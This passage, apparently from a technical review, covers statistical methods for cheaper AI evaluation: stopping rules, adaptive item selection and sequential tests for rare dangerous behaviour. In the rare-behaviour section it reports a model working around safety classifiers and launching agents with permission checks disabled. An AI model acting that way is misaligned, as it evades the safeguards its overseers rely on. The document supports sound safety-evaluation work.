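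They also simulated a team that replaces its current model only if a new one is at least 2 points better. The team stopped testing when it had established such an improvement or when one had become unlikely, which took 63% of the examples on average. In another simulation, developers discarded models that scored below 60 points and measured the rest to within 2 points. This took 30% of the examples, compared with 50% when they measured every model. But in the main experiment, measuring every model to within 2 points took only about 30%, so it is hard to tell how many examples the threshold saved.

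### May one really stop for any reason?

Arviv and colleagues write that their statistical guarantees hold, at least in principle, whatever the user's reason for stopping. Earlier in the paper, they say that their method requires a preset number of looks at the data.

The two statements are compatible if the evaluator stops at one of the planned looks. Pocock's limit keeps the total chance of finding a false difference across those looks to 5%, and stopping early for lack of money or interest cannot raise it.

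Adding looks beyond those planned can raise the false rejection rate. If an evaluator plans five looks, finds nothing significant and takes another fifteen at the same spacing with the same limit, the rate rises from 5% to about 9.5%. This mistake is easy to avoid on a benchmark, because the number of examples is fixed. With 600 examples at the first look and 100 more at each later one, 139 looks cover a benchmark of 14,400, so the evaluator can plan for 139 and stop at any of them. The rate can still rise if someone collects more examples because the result was disappointing.

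The guarantee also does not allow an evaluator who stops early without finding a significant difference to conclude that the models are equally good. That conclusion requires an interval that lies entirely within the equivalence margin.

The 5% also applies to one pair of models at a time. Arviv and colleagues acknowledge that comparing many pairs requires a further correction. They left it out for simplicity, though they also rank five models by comparing them in pairs. If five models are equally good and an evaluator compares every pair on a fixed sample at the 5% level, at least one false winner appears about 29% of the time. A sequential ranking without the correction has much the same problem, and it gets worse with more models, since a leaderboard of 206 models has 21,115 pairs.

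### How optstop decides

Pilditch built optstop, a free software tool, for the first aim of getting a precise score. An evaluator can let it stop a live evaluation or apply it to finished results. In a third mode, which Pilditch calls shadow mode, the evaluation runs to the end while optstop records when it would have stopped the evaluation.

The tool has to combine questions that differ in difficulty and may have had different numbers of repeats. For answers that are simply right or wrong, it uses a hierarchical Bayesian model. Let $\theta_i$ be the chance that the model answers question $i$ correctly, and $s_i$ the number of correct answers in $n_i$ repeats. Then

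$$\ln\frac{\theta_i}{1-\theta_i}=\mu+\sigma z_i,\qquad s_i\sim\text{Binomial}(n_i,\theta_i)$$

where $\mu$ stands for the model's general ability, $\sigma$ for how much the questions differ, and $z_i$ for how far question $i$ is from typical. The software estimates all of these together, so a question with only one or two answers borrows information from the others. It then calculates a 97% credible interval, a range that contains the average of the $\theta_i$ with 97% probability according to the model.

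optstop ends the evaluation when this interval is narrower than a target, 5 points in the main tests, which means plus or minus 2.5. It can also stop repeating a single question once the model's behaviour on it is clear. A fallback rule watches how fast the interval is shrinking and stops when it has levelled off. If neither rule applies, the evaluation runs to its planned end. An extra safeguard delays stopping when the success rate is below 1%.

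For ratings from 0 to 10, optstop estimates the most common rating instead of the average, so it needs different stopping rules. It stops when the range for that rating is narrow and the ratings are not too spread out. If no rating stands out, it stops once it has a precise estimate of how spread out they are.

### Nine tests and their savings

Pilditch tested three kinds of score at three levels of performance. For right-or-wrong answers, the older models GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o took tests in mathematics, science and general knowledge, with success rates of about 5%, 50% and 83%. For ratings and continuous scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did writing tasks, and Pilditch varied its performance by limiting its answers to 50, 500 or 5,000 tokens. Each test had ten planned repeats and 200 questions, though two questions failed to load in one test. All nine tests ran in shadow mode, so the shortened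 and full results come from the same answers.

The next table shows when optstop would have stopped. The two approximate figures follow from the average savings Pilditch reports. The last column compares the number of trials used with the number needed to ask each question once.

| Kind of score and level | Trials used | What ended the test | Saving against ten repeats | Saving against one pass |
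|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong, low | 318 | narrow interval | 84% | none |
| Right or wrong, middle | 815 | narrow interval | 59% | none |
| Right or wrong, high | about 460 | narrow interval | 77% | none |
| Rating, low | about 490 | clear most common rating | 75% | none |
| Rating, middle | 857 | precise estimate of spread | 57% | none |
| Rating, high | 152 | clear most common rating | 92% | 24% |
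| Continuous, low | 54 | narrow interval | 97% | 73% |
| Continuous, middle | 142 | narrow interval | 93% | 29% |
| Continuous, high | 100 | narrow interval | 95% | 50% |

The fallback rule ended none of the tests. It worked on artificial data, but only after Pilditch made it a hundred times easier to satisfy than it is by default, so its behaviour in ordinary use is still unknown.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortened scores differed from the full ones by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most. The largest difference was in a continuous test that stopped after 100 of the 200 questions. On those 100 questions, the full run's scores differed from the shortened ones by only 0.003 on average, so most of the difference came from the questions the test never reached. Pilditch also calculated scores from fixed samples of the same sizes, taken in 100 random orders. For right-or-wrong and continuous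 scores, their averages were within 0.017 of the full result. optstop therefore helps by finding a sufficient sample size while the test is running, but the answers it collects are no more informative than those in an ordinary sample of that size.

The ten repeats explain much of the saving. Asking each of 200 questions once takes 200 trials, which is already 90% fewer than 2,000. Four of the nine tests stopped within that first pass. If every test had been planned as a single pass, optstop would have saved about 20% of the trials in total, compared with an average of 81% against ten repeats. The saving was also smaller in an experiment with 100 questions and five repeats. At the same precision target, optstop saved 52% and 46% on two right-or-wrong tests, even though the models scored very high on both and high scores need fewer trials.

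Still, ten repeats is a reasonable plan for someone who wants this much precision. In the worst case, where the model has an even chance of getting each question right, a 97% interval of plus or minus 2.5 points takes about 1,884 trials, or between nine and ten repeats of 200 questions. Evaluators who would have planned only one or two repeats cannot expect savings like Pilditch's. AISI concedes that smaller designs may save less, but argues that cutting even a few trials is worthwhile when each one is long and expensive. The nine tests used short questions and writing tasks, so they provide no direct evidence about long, expensive trials. It is safer to call the design of 200 questions and ten repeats "illustrative", as Pilditch does in the full paper, than "representative", as in the abstract for the ICML conference.

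### What optstop's interval leaves out

The interval is for the model's average on the questions it has answered, so it leaves out the uncertainty from asking these questions rather than others of the same kind.

Pilditch showed the effect in a simulation that drew questions from a population with a known average success rate and gave each question ten trials. The 94% intervals contained the true average only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes the gap to limited samples and to the difficulty of estimating a population average indirectly.

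If the true average is $m$, the questions in this simulation vary in difficulty with a variance of $m(1-m)/11$, and chance in the ten answers to each question adds the same amount. An interval that allows for only one of these two parts is too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt2$, so a 94% interval should contain the true average about 82% of the time. Adding questions would not raise that percentage, because both parts shrink at the same rate.

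On the science test GPQA Diamond, for example, GPT-4o scored about 50%, and optstop reached its target of plus or minus 2.5 points after 815 trials. The same precision would have taken 1,884 independent trials on new questions. Optstop needed fewer because GPT-4o was fairly consistent on individual questions, nearly always getting some right and others wrong. But if the questions differ that much, 198 of them can give the model's success rate on similar questions only to within roughly plus or minus 6 points, however often it answers each one.

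An evaluator can use the narrower interval only when comparing models on exactly these 198 questions. An evaluator who wants to know how well a model answers graduate-level science questions in general should spend money on more questions instead of more repeats.

### Betting on a model's score

Hsu and Shekhar want evaluators to be able to check the score after every answer without deciding in advance how many times they will check. They use a confidence sequence built from bets against every possible score.

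In the simplest version, the computer picks a question at random, and the model's answer is worth $x=1$ if it is right and $x=0$ if it is wrong. The bet against a candidate score $m$ then multiplies its wealth by

$$1+\lambda(x-m)$$

The evaluator chooses $\lambda$, which sets the size and direction of the bet, before seeing the answer. If the true score is $m$, $x$ averages $m$, so the factor averages 1 and the bet is fair.

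For example, a bet against a score of 50% with $\lambda=1.2$ multiplies the wealth by 1.6 after a right answer and by 0.4 after a wrong one. If the model is right 80% of the time, the wealth reaches 20 after about 17 questions on average, and the evaluator can then rule out 50%.

Hsu and Shekhar speed this up by using the results of earlier models on the same benchmark to predict which questions a new model will get right. They replace $x$ with

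$$\Phi=\bar p+\frac{x-p_i}{N q_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of questions, $\bar p$ the average predicted success rate, $p_i$ the prediction for the question asked, and $q_i$ the probability of asking it. The prediction supplies a first estimate, which the answer corrects. Averaged over the choice of question, the correction exactly cancels any error in $\bar p$. A bad prediction can therefore slow the evaluation down but cannot make the interval wrong. The formula also allows the evaluator to ask some questions more often than others, though Hsu and Shekhar found that choosing them uniformly at random was hard to beat.

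They measured stopping times in simulations with 500 questions. Each evaluation stopped when the full width of the interval fell to a target between 5 and 15 points, and runs that had not reached the target after 500 draws counted as 500 draws. Stopping times depended heavily on how closely the new model resembled the earlier ones. Bets based on $\Phi$ worked better for an unfamiliar model than bets based on likelihood ratios, which use the predictions more directly.

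If a model is right 80% of the time, the simple method with the best possible bet needs about 200 questions to rule out 72.5% and about 1,630 to rule out 77.5%. An ordinary 95% interval of plus or minus 2.5 points at this score needs 983 questions. With 500 draws, an evaluator using the simple method can therefore hope for a rough score but not a precise one.

In these simulations, each question had one fixed answer and the target was the share of right answers on the benchmark, so asking all 500 questions once would have given the exact score. Because the betting method can draw the same question more than once, 500 uniform draws cover only about 316 different questions, and the result is still an interval. The method is more useful when the benchmark is too large to finish.

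The guarantee applies to the mathematical method, which tests every possible score. The program tests only a few hundred evenly spaced scores, and Hsu and Shekhar warn that this shortcut is not valid in general. In their simulations, the intervals contained the true score about as often as they should, but they ran each setting at most 50 times, which is too few to detect a small shortfall.

### What is the saving measured against?

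A reported saving is the reduction from the number of trials planned, so a plan with more trials than necessary makes any stopping rule look good. The 815 trials used on GPQA Diamond are 59% fewer than ten repeats of its 198 questions would take, but only 18% fewer than five repeats would take, and they are more than four repeats would take.

A better baseline is the smallest fixed plan that would achieve the same aim. The table compares this with the baselines that the three papers used.

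| | Arviv and colleagues | Pilditch | Hsu and Shekhar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | at most a 5% chance of a false difference between two models over all planned looks | an interval no wider than the target when a precision rule stops the test, but no fixed error rate | at least a 95% chance that the interval contains the score at every check |
| Main condition | a preset number of looks | a random order and a statistical model that fits | bets against every possible score |
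| Baseline used | the whole benchmark, about 14,400 examples | 200 questions with ten repeats | a limit of 500 draws |
| Reported result | 80% saved at plus or minus 2.5 points | 57% to 97% saved | average stopping times for five target widths |
| Smallest fixed plan | 1,537 examples | about 1,884 trials for right-or-wrong answers | 500 questions, for an exact score |

Pilditch's savings of 57% to 83% on right-or-wrong answers meet this standard, provided the evaluator cares only about the questions in the test. The 80% saving on the leaderboard does not meet it, because a fixed sample about half as large would have given the same precision.

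The savings on pairwise comparisons are more convincing. Pairs of models less than about a point apart typically needed all 14,400 examples, and nobody could know in advance which pairs those were. An evaluator who wanted to separate as many pairs as possible would have had to plan to run the whole benchmark for every pair, so the 60% saving on pairs further apart is real.

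## Can a model be scored on questions chosen as it answers?

A stopping rule sets how many questions a model answers, but not which ones. Pilditch's optstop, for example, can ask questions in random order until the score is precise enough. An evaluator can also reduce the number of trials by choosing each question based on the answers so far. A model that has just solved several hard algebra problems will almost certainly solve an easy one, so asking it would reveal little.

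Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, reviewed 119 papers on estimating a model's full benchmark result from only part of the work. They sorted the papers by main contribution:

| Group | What the evaluator does | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Content-based | picks a fixed subset at random or from the content of the questions | 10 |
| Historical-response | picks a fixed subset using earlier models' answers | 26 |
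| Target-conditioned | runs a cheap check on the new model, then fixes its subset | 15 |
| Cross-benchmark | shares the work across several benchmarks | 14 |
| Adaptive item selection | uses the answers so far to pick the next question | 21 |
| Sequential decision and stopping | uses the answers so far to decide when to stop or which model to choose | 15 |
| Analysis and foundations | studies how redundant and reliable benchmarks are | 18 |

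### How adaptive testing works

Computerized adaptive testing comes from education, where it gives each student questions of suitable difficulty. It needs an item bank, a collection of questions whose properties are already known from other people's answers. For AI models, the evaluator estimates these properties from earlier models' answers.

In a common version, each question has a difficulty $b$ and a discrimination $a$, which measures how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. If $\theta$ is a model's ability, its chance of answering correctly is

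$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty. With a high $a$, it rises steeply around that point.

The computer starts from an average ability and asks the question that should improve the estimate most. The usual measure of this is the Fisher information:

$$I=a^2P(1-P)$$

A question is most informative when the model has an even chance of getting it right. After each answer, the computer re-estimates the model's ability and picks the next question. If abilities in the population of models have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the estimate is roughly $1/\sqrt{1+\sum I}$, where $I$ is the information from each question and the sum covers the questions asked so far. The test stops when the standard error falls below a limit the evaluator set beforehand.

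### A test with three questions

Suppose the bank has five questions and the average ability is 0. The last three columns show how informative each question is at the moment of each choice:

| Question | Difficulty | Discrimination | First choice, ability 0 | Second choice, ability 0.52 | Third choice, ability 1.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 2 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| B | 0 | 2 | **1.00** | – | – |
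| C | 0.5 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 0.42 | **0.80** | – |
| E | 2 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.19 | **0.49** |

The computer asks B first. The model gets it right, so the most probable ability rises to 0.52 and the standard error falls from 1 to 0.75. Question C now matches the estimated ability almost exactly, but the computer asks D next, which is three times as informative because it discriminates better. The model gets D right too, which raises the estimate to 1.10. It then gets E wrong, and the estimate falls to 1.00, with a standard error of 0.59.

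The model got two of the three questions right, but 67% would be a poor estimate of its score on the whole bank because the computer chose the questions. According to the formula, a model with an ability of 1.00 should get 62% of the bank right. A model that got A and B right and D wrong would also score two out of three, but its estimated ability would be 0.35 because its questions were easier.

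Three questions are too few for a precise estimate. To bring the standard error down to 0.3, a test would need at least 11 questions this good, because each can add at most 1 to the total information.

### Fluid Benchmarking

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied this method to language models during training. They built item banks for six benchmarks from the results of 102 models, then tested six other models at 61 to 94 checkpoints each. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training.

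A good test of a skill should predict results on other tests of the same skill. Hofmann and colleagues therefore checked how far a model's rank on one benchmark was from its rank on another. The table gives the average distance, so lower is better:

| Questions per benchmark | Random questions, share right | Random questions, ability estimate | Chosen questions, ability estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
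| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

With 10 questions, more than half of the improvement came from estimating ability instead of counting right answers. Ability can be estimated from random questions too. Choosing the questions helped less, and with 500 questions it made almost no difference to this measure. The figures are somewhat noisy, since random questions scored by the share answered correctly did worse with 100 questions than with 50.

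Choosing the questions did more to steady the results. With 500 questions, a measure of how much the score jumped from one checkpoint to the next was 4.9, compared with 10.2 for random questions scored by the share answered correctly. The method also avoided mislabelled questions, those with a wrong official answer, because they tend to be poor at separating strong models from weak ones. On MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, a random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, and a chosen set contained 0.01.

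Hofmann and colleagues mostly used a fixed number of questions, but they also tried a stopping rule on one model and one benchmark. The test ended when the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. The test took about 20 questions early in training and over 80 midway through.

### How good is a good ranking?

Many studies of adaptive testing report how well a short test reproduces the ranking from the full benchmark. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) did this for six safety benchmarks, ranking ten models at a time, none of which had been used to build the question bank. The target was a rank correlation above 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. Wherever adaptive testing could reach that target, it reduced the number of questions by at least 80%. On AIR-Bench 2024, the reduction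 was 99.9%, from 5,694 questions to about six.

But a correlation of 0.90 allows many mistakes in the order of closely ranked models. If the first model swaps places with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all ten models are in the wrong place and the correlation is still 0.94. Six questions may sort models into safer and less safe groups, but a developer choosing between two similar models needs more questions.

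In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) direct the questions to those close pairs. Their method extends adaptive testing to tasks with graded scores, such as translation and summarization. It ranks several models together and stops testing a model once its rank relative to its neighbours is clear. While the order of a pair is still unclear, the method favours the cheaper model for the next question.

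In tests with four models at a time, this method used 2% of the questions and reached a Kendall correlation of 0.75, which depends on how many pairs of models are in the right order. Random questions on the same budget reached 0.62. Four models make six pairs, so the adaptive method got about 0.75 pairs wrong on average, compared with about 1.1 for random questions. The method can report a tie when the budget runs out. Balkır and colleagues found that 99% of the orderings it marked as confident were right.

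### Predict the answers, then correct the prediction

An ability estimate depends on the formula for $P$. If a model is good at chemistry and bad at history, a single number for ability may describe it poorly, and asking more questions won't necessarily fix the error. With random sampling, evaluators can use earlier models' results without having to trust them.

Suppose a benchmark has 12,000 questions, and an evaluator predicts from earlier results that a new model will get 70% of them right. The evaluator then asks the model 400 of the questions, chosen at random. The predictions for those 400 average 71%, but the model gets only 66% right. The predictions were 5 points too high on the sample, so the evaluator subtracts 5 points from 70% and reports 65%.

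Hsu and Shekhar's bets use the same correction, which keeps the estimate unbiased even if the predictions are very poor. Good predictions make the estimate more precise, because the only remaining uncertainty comes from the prediction errors.

The evaluator can save more by asking unpredictable questions more often. Each correction must then be divided by the probability of asking that question, so that questions asked more often do not count too much. For example, suppose a model gets half of a benchmark right. Earlier results predict its answers to half of the questions with certainty, and its answers to the rest are like coin tosses. Random sampling has a variance of 0.25 per question asked. Predicting the answers and correcting for errors halves that to 0.125, and asking only the unpredictable questions halves it again, to 0.0625. The evaluator then needs a quarter as many questions as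 random sampling would for the same precision.

*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) introduces a method of this kind, Factorized Active Querying. The method describes each model and each question by a short list of numbers, uses these to predict the answers, and updates its predictions after every answer. Early in the test it favours the questions that reveal most about the new model, and later it favours those whose answers are hardest to predict. Every question keeps some chance of selection, because each correction is divided by the question's probability of selection and a tiny probability could make the correction huge.

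The study used results from about 4,400 models on a public leaderboard. The older half provided the historical data, and the newer half served as test cases. When the historical data was complete, the method was as precise as uniform random sampling with four to five times as many questions. On MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions, 1,500 chosen questions gave as narrow an interval as 7,515 random ones did.

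The comparison with the strongest alternative, which showed a gain of 1.8 to 2.4 times, is safer to rely on than the comparison with uniform sampling. Wu and colleagues define uniform sampling so that the number of questions asked varies by chance, but the evaluator divides the number of right answers by the planned number of questions. For a model that scores 50%, the resulting estimate has twice the variance of one from an ordinary random sample of fixed size.

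The method guarantees that its estimate of the model's score on the full benchmark is unbiased, however poor the predictions are, and that the coverage of its 95% interval approaches 95% as the number of questions grows. In the experiments, coverage fell short of 95% by less than one percentage point even at the smallest budgets, and it was about the same for newer models as for older ones. Wu and colleagues also calculated a simple interval that is valid at any sample size, but with 1,200 questions it was plus or minus 157 percentage points, too wide to be useful for a score between 0 and 100%.

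The interval is valid only if the number of questions is fixed in advance, so an evaluator who wants to stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough needs a confidence sequence like Hsu and Shekhar's.

### What the savings cost

The item bank must first be calibrated on results from many models. Balkır and colleagues used 17 models at four settings each, which took 68 full runs per benchmark, and they estimate that the savings from using the bank offset this work after about 70 further evaluations. Public leaderboards can supply the data without new runs, but a new or confidential benchmark has no such history. For this reason, Pilditch's optstop does not require a calibrated bank.

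Wu and colleagues' method can work with incomplete records, but its advantage shrinks. With only 0.1% of the historical answers, it was slightly better than the alternatives for most budgets. On a benchmark with no history of its own, it used information from MMLU-Pro and gained at most 32% over uniform sampling. Without any relevant information, there is no reason to expect a gain.

The new models must also resemble the old ones. Hofmann and colleagues point out that if no earlier model could answer certain questions, the bank gives them all the same maximum difficulty. A much stronger model would quickly reach those questions, and the computer would have no good way to choose among them. Ling and colleagues report that when models change a lot, methods based on earlier answers can lose their advantage over random sampling. Correction keeps the score unbiased in that case, but it can't restore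 the saving in questions.

Random sampling also catches up as the number of questions grows. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) compares it with tinyBenchmarks, which uses earlier models' answers to pick a representative subset. With 10 questions from MMLU, tinyBenchmarks could reliably rank models 12.5 points apart, while random sampling needed a gap of 20 points. With 500 questions, both could separate models 2 points apart. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) tests a method that uses only five earlier models to select a good random subset. It performed best when few earlier models were available, and stayed close to the strongest alternatives even when they could use thousands of them.

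Adaptive testing gives different models different questions. Ling and colleagues warn that this makes it harder to compare models directly and to reproduce results, and they recommend keeping a complete log of each test. Anyone checking a result has to examine the item bank and the estimation method as well as the answers.

Choosing tasks one at a time can also take longer than running the full set. Suppose each task takes ten minutes and the evaluator can run a thousand at once. The full set finishes in ten minutes, but 50 tasks chosen one at a time take more than eight hours. Choosing tasks in batches would shorten the wait, but an answer could not guide the choice of other tasks in the same batch. Wu and colleagues leave batches to future work.

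A fixed subset gives every model the same questions, and the evaluator can run them all at once instead of waiting for each answer before choosing the next question. Spagliardi and colleagues chose one informative subset per benchmark, which cut the number of questions by 80% to 99.8%. However, some questions in a fixed subset will be too easy or too hard to reveal much about a particular model.

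## How many trials does a test for rare dangerous behaviour need?

Most of the benchmark scores discussed so far were between 5% and 85%, but dangerous behaviour can be much rarer. An agent might delete files it should not touch in one run out of a thousand, and the evaluator has to decide whether that is rare enough for the model to pass. This is like Wald's original problem of deciding whether a lot has few enough duds to be accepted.

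### Designing the rule

A trial is a failure if the model does the dangerous thing, and clean if it does not. Suppose a failure rate of 0.1% is tolerable and 1% is not. Alpha is then the probability of rejecting a model with a 0.1% failure rate, and beta is the probability of passing a model with a 1% failure rate. The evaluator wants both probabilities to be at most 5%.

With these error rates, Wald's limits for the likelihood ratio are 19 and 1/19. A failure is ten times as probable at 1% as at 0.1%, so each one multiplies the ratio by 10. A clean trial multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, which lowers it by less than 1%. The ratio starts at 1 and takes 326 clean trials to reach the passing limit of 1/19, and each failure adds about 254 to the number of clean trials needed.

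| Failures so far | Pass at trial | Fail if the last failure came by trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 326 | – |
| 1 | 581 | – |
| 2 | 837 | 185 |
| 3 | 1,092 | 440 |
| 4 | 1,348 | 696 |

No model can pass before trial 326, but two failures in the first 185 trials are enough to fail one.

### Checking and repairing it

Wald's formulas give an average of about 393 trials for a model that fails 0.1% of the time and 188 for one that fails 1% of the time. Adding up the probabilities of all possible runs gives 415 and 247. The formulas leave out overshoot, which is large here because a single failure can raise the likelihood ratio far above the threshold of 19.

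The same calculation gives the true error rates. The test fails 2.3% of tolerable models, well within the limit, but passes 5.1% of intolerable ones, which is slightly too many. The test also has no maximum length.

Two changes solve both problems. The evaluator asks for one more clean trial at each passing point, and fails any model at its third failure. The adjusted rule is short enough to write on a card:

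- Pass the model after 327 trials with no failures, 582 with one or 838 with two.
- Fail it if two failures come in the first 185 trials, or as soon as a third one comes.

This table compares the rule with two fixed plans. In each case the evaluator stops once the verdict is certain.

| Rule | Fails a 0.1% model | Passes a 1% model | Average trials at 0.1% | Average trials at 1% | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
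| No failures in 299 trials | 25.9% | 4.95% | 259 | 95 | 299 |
| At most two failures in 628 trials | 2.6% | 4.98% | 622 | 293 | 628 |
| Wald's test | 2.3% | 5.11% | 415 | 247 | none |
| Adjusted test | 4.4% | 4.96% | 404 | 231 | 838 |

The smallest fixed plan that keeps both error rates within 5% uses 628 trials. The adjusted test uses about a third fewer on a tolerable model and about a fifth fewer on an intolerable one.

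### Why not just run 299 clean trials?

A model with a 1% failure rate has a slightly less than 5% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure, so 299 clean trials exclude that rate with 95% confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses this number to show that existing benchmarks can settle some questions. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to exclude a 1% rate if its requests behave like independent trials.

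This plan's weakness is that it fails about a quarter of models whose true rate is only 0.1%. Models between the two rates fail more often. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that, under the same rule, a model with a rate of 0.5% passes only 22% of the time.

A developer whose model fails once in 299 trials will want to continue. The evaluator might agree and switch to the plan that allows two failures in 628. Each plan on its own passes at most 5% of intolerable models, but switching after a failure raises this to 8.1%. The adjusted test allows for one or two failures from the start, so the evaluator doesn't have to change the plan halfway.

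### The floor under a clean verdict

Sequential testing is fast when a model fails often. A model that fails 5% of the time reaches its second failure, which ends the test, after about 40 trials on average. But a model that never fails still needs 327 trials to pass, and no stopping rule could reduce that by much.

To see why, suppose some rule passes a model after $n$ clean trials. A model with a 1% failure rate produces $n$ clean trials with probability $0.99^n$, and the rule must then pass it too. Keeping this probability at or below 5% requires

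$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 298.1$$

so the minimum is 299. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, prove a more general version, which also covers rules that choose the next test from earlier results or stop partly at random. For a single-step task, any such rule needs at least 298.1 trials on average when every trial is clean.

The adjusted test needs 28 more trials than the minimum because it also lets some models pass after one or two failures. Those later passes use up part of the 5% allowance, so the requirement for passing with no failures has to be stricter.

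The floor also limits how much a sequential test can save. ISO puts the maximum saving from sequential plans at 85% for very good lots. Here, even with a perfect model, a sequential test saves only 48% of the trials in the 628-trial plan, because that plan allows just two failures and is already close to the floor.

### One failure in ten thousand

The minimum number of trials is roughly three divided by the intolerable rate, so a rate one-tenth as high requires ten times as many trials. The last column assumes the tolerable rate is a tenth of the intolerable one.

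| Intolerable rate | Fewest clean trials for any rule | Clean trials for Wald's test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 326 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,270 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 32,715 |

At ten minutes per trial, 29,956 trials take 208 days if they run one after another. An evaluator can run many at once, but still has to pay for them all.

Rates this low occur in practice. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found its model Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and launching other agents with permission checks switched off. These acts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored during internal use. A test of 299 similar trials would have had at most a 3% chance of catching such an act.

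Manufacturers have the same difficulty when they count defects in parts per million. According to ISO, some inspectors respond by accepting higher error rates, and some stop sampling.

### Getting more from each trial

Since stopping rules cannot reduce the minimum number of trials, researchers have tried to learn more from each trial. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, note that ordinary sampling takes ten million trials to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate. They tested three small models on school mathematics problems, varying the names and numbers, and found that failures were concentrated in certain versions of a problem. For one model and one problem about coloured golf balls, 82% of the failures came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

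Kim and colleagues' method learns which inputs tend to cause failures, samples those more often, and gives each failure less weight to compensate. At best, it reached the same precision with 156 times fewer trials. But it learns only from failures, so if a round of sampling produces none, the next round samples in the same way. They also left out model-problem combinations with too few failures to measure. The method is therefore good at measuring a failure that evaluators have already found, but much less useful for showing that a model with no observed failures is safe.

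In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead extrapolate from estimates of how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour. They use the highest of these probabilities to forecast what will happen with many more queries. The forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as in the test. But they depend on the pattern continuing, so they do not give the kind of guarantee that 29,956 clean trials would.

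If a dangerous task has several steps, testing each step separately can take far fewer trials. Suppose an agent must complete four steps in a row, and the evaluator starts it at the beginning of each step to see whether it can complete that step. Under the conditions that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues set out, two failed attempts at each step, eight in all, are enough to show with 95% confidence that a run from start to finish succeeds at most 1% of the time. Showing the same by testing the whole task would take 299 runs.

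This works because all four steps must succeed, so completing the task can be rare even if each step is fairly likely to succeed. But a real agent may try again after a setback. In one example, an agent fails ten times at each of four steps, and the evaluator wants 97.5% confidence that it will complete the task at most 1% of the time. The evidence supports that claim for up to 169 attempts at individual steps if every setback sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if it keeps its progress. The calculation also assumes that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in real use than in the test, which the test itself cannot check.

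### optstop's safeguard

A rule that stops testing when the interval around the estimated success rate is narrow can stop too early to catch rare behaviour. If a model has not yet succeeded at a dangerous task, the estimate is close to zero and the interval narrows quickly, even though a later trial might succeed. According to AISI, finding a single rare success can be the whole point of such a test.

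optstop therefore becomes more cautious when the estimated success rate falls below 1%. It multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. With the usual target of 5 percentage points, the actual interval has to be narrower than 1 point. The fallback rule also becomes five times stricter.

Pilditch tested the multiplier on artificial data with 200 questions and ten repeats. The intended success rate was 1%, but the actual rate in the data was 0.65%. Without the multiplier, the evaluation stopped after 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7%, about four times the actual rate. With the width multiplied by five, it stopped after 910 trials with an estimate of 0.8%. With multipliers of 10 and 50, it took between 1,590 and 1,920 trials, and the estimate improved only slightly.

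This supports the choice of five, but Pilditch used a more cautious setting than the default, switching the safeguard on for estimated rates below 10% rather than 1%. At 120 trials the estimate was still 2.7%, so under the default setting the safeguard might have been off and the evaluation could have stopped there. An evaluator looking for rare behaviour should raise the default threshold.

The safeguard adds trials only when the score is low, so the evaluator must score the dangerous act as 1 and everything else as 0. If refusals score 1 instead, a model that refuses 99.9% of the time gets a high score and no extra trials.

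Even with the right settings, optstop cannot produce the result in the example above. Its statistical model keeps the estimated rate for every question at or above 0.25%, so it cannot report an average of 0.1%. It is better suited to measuring how often a model does something than to certifying that a behaviour is extremely rare.

### When a wrong pass costs more

Equal error rates make sense if both mistakes are about equally serious. Industry usually sets alpha at 5% and beta at 10%, which favours the producer. When a wrong pass could lead to the release of a dangerous model and a wrong fail means a delay and more testing, beta should be smaller than alpha.

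A lower beta raises the number of clean trials needed for a pass. These figures are for Wald's test with the same two failure rates as before:

| Passes an intolerable model | Fails a tolerable model | Clean trials to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 326 |
| 1% | 5% | 504 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 758 |
| 1% | 20% | 485 |

Reducing beta from 1% to 0.1% adds 254 trials, as does one failure, because both increase the required evidence by a factor of ten. Allowing the test to wrongly fail models more often barely reduces the number of trials needed to pass, but it ends other tests sooner. For example, with alpha at 20% and beta at 1%, one failure in the first 78 trials is enough to fail the model.

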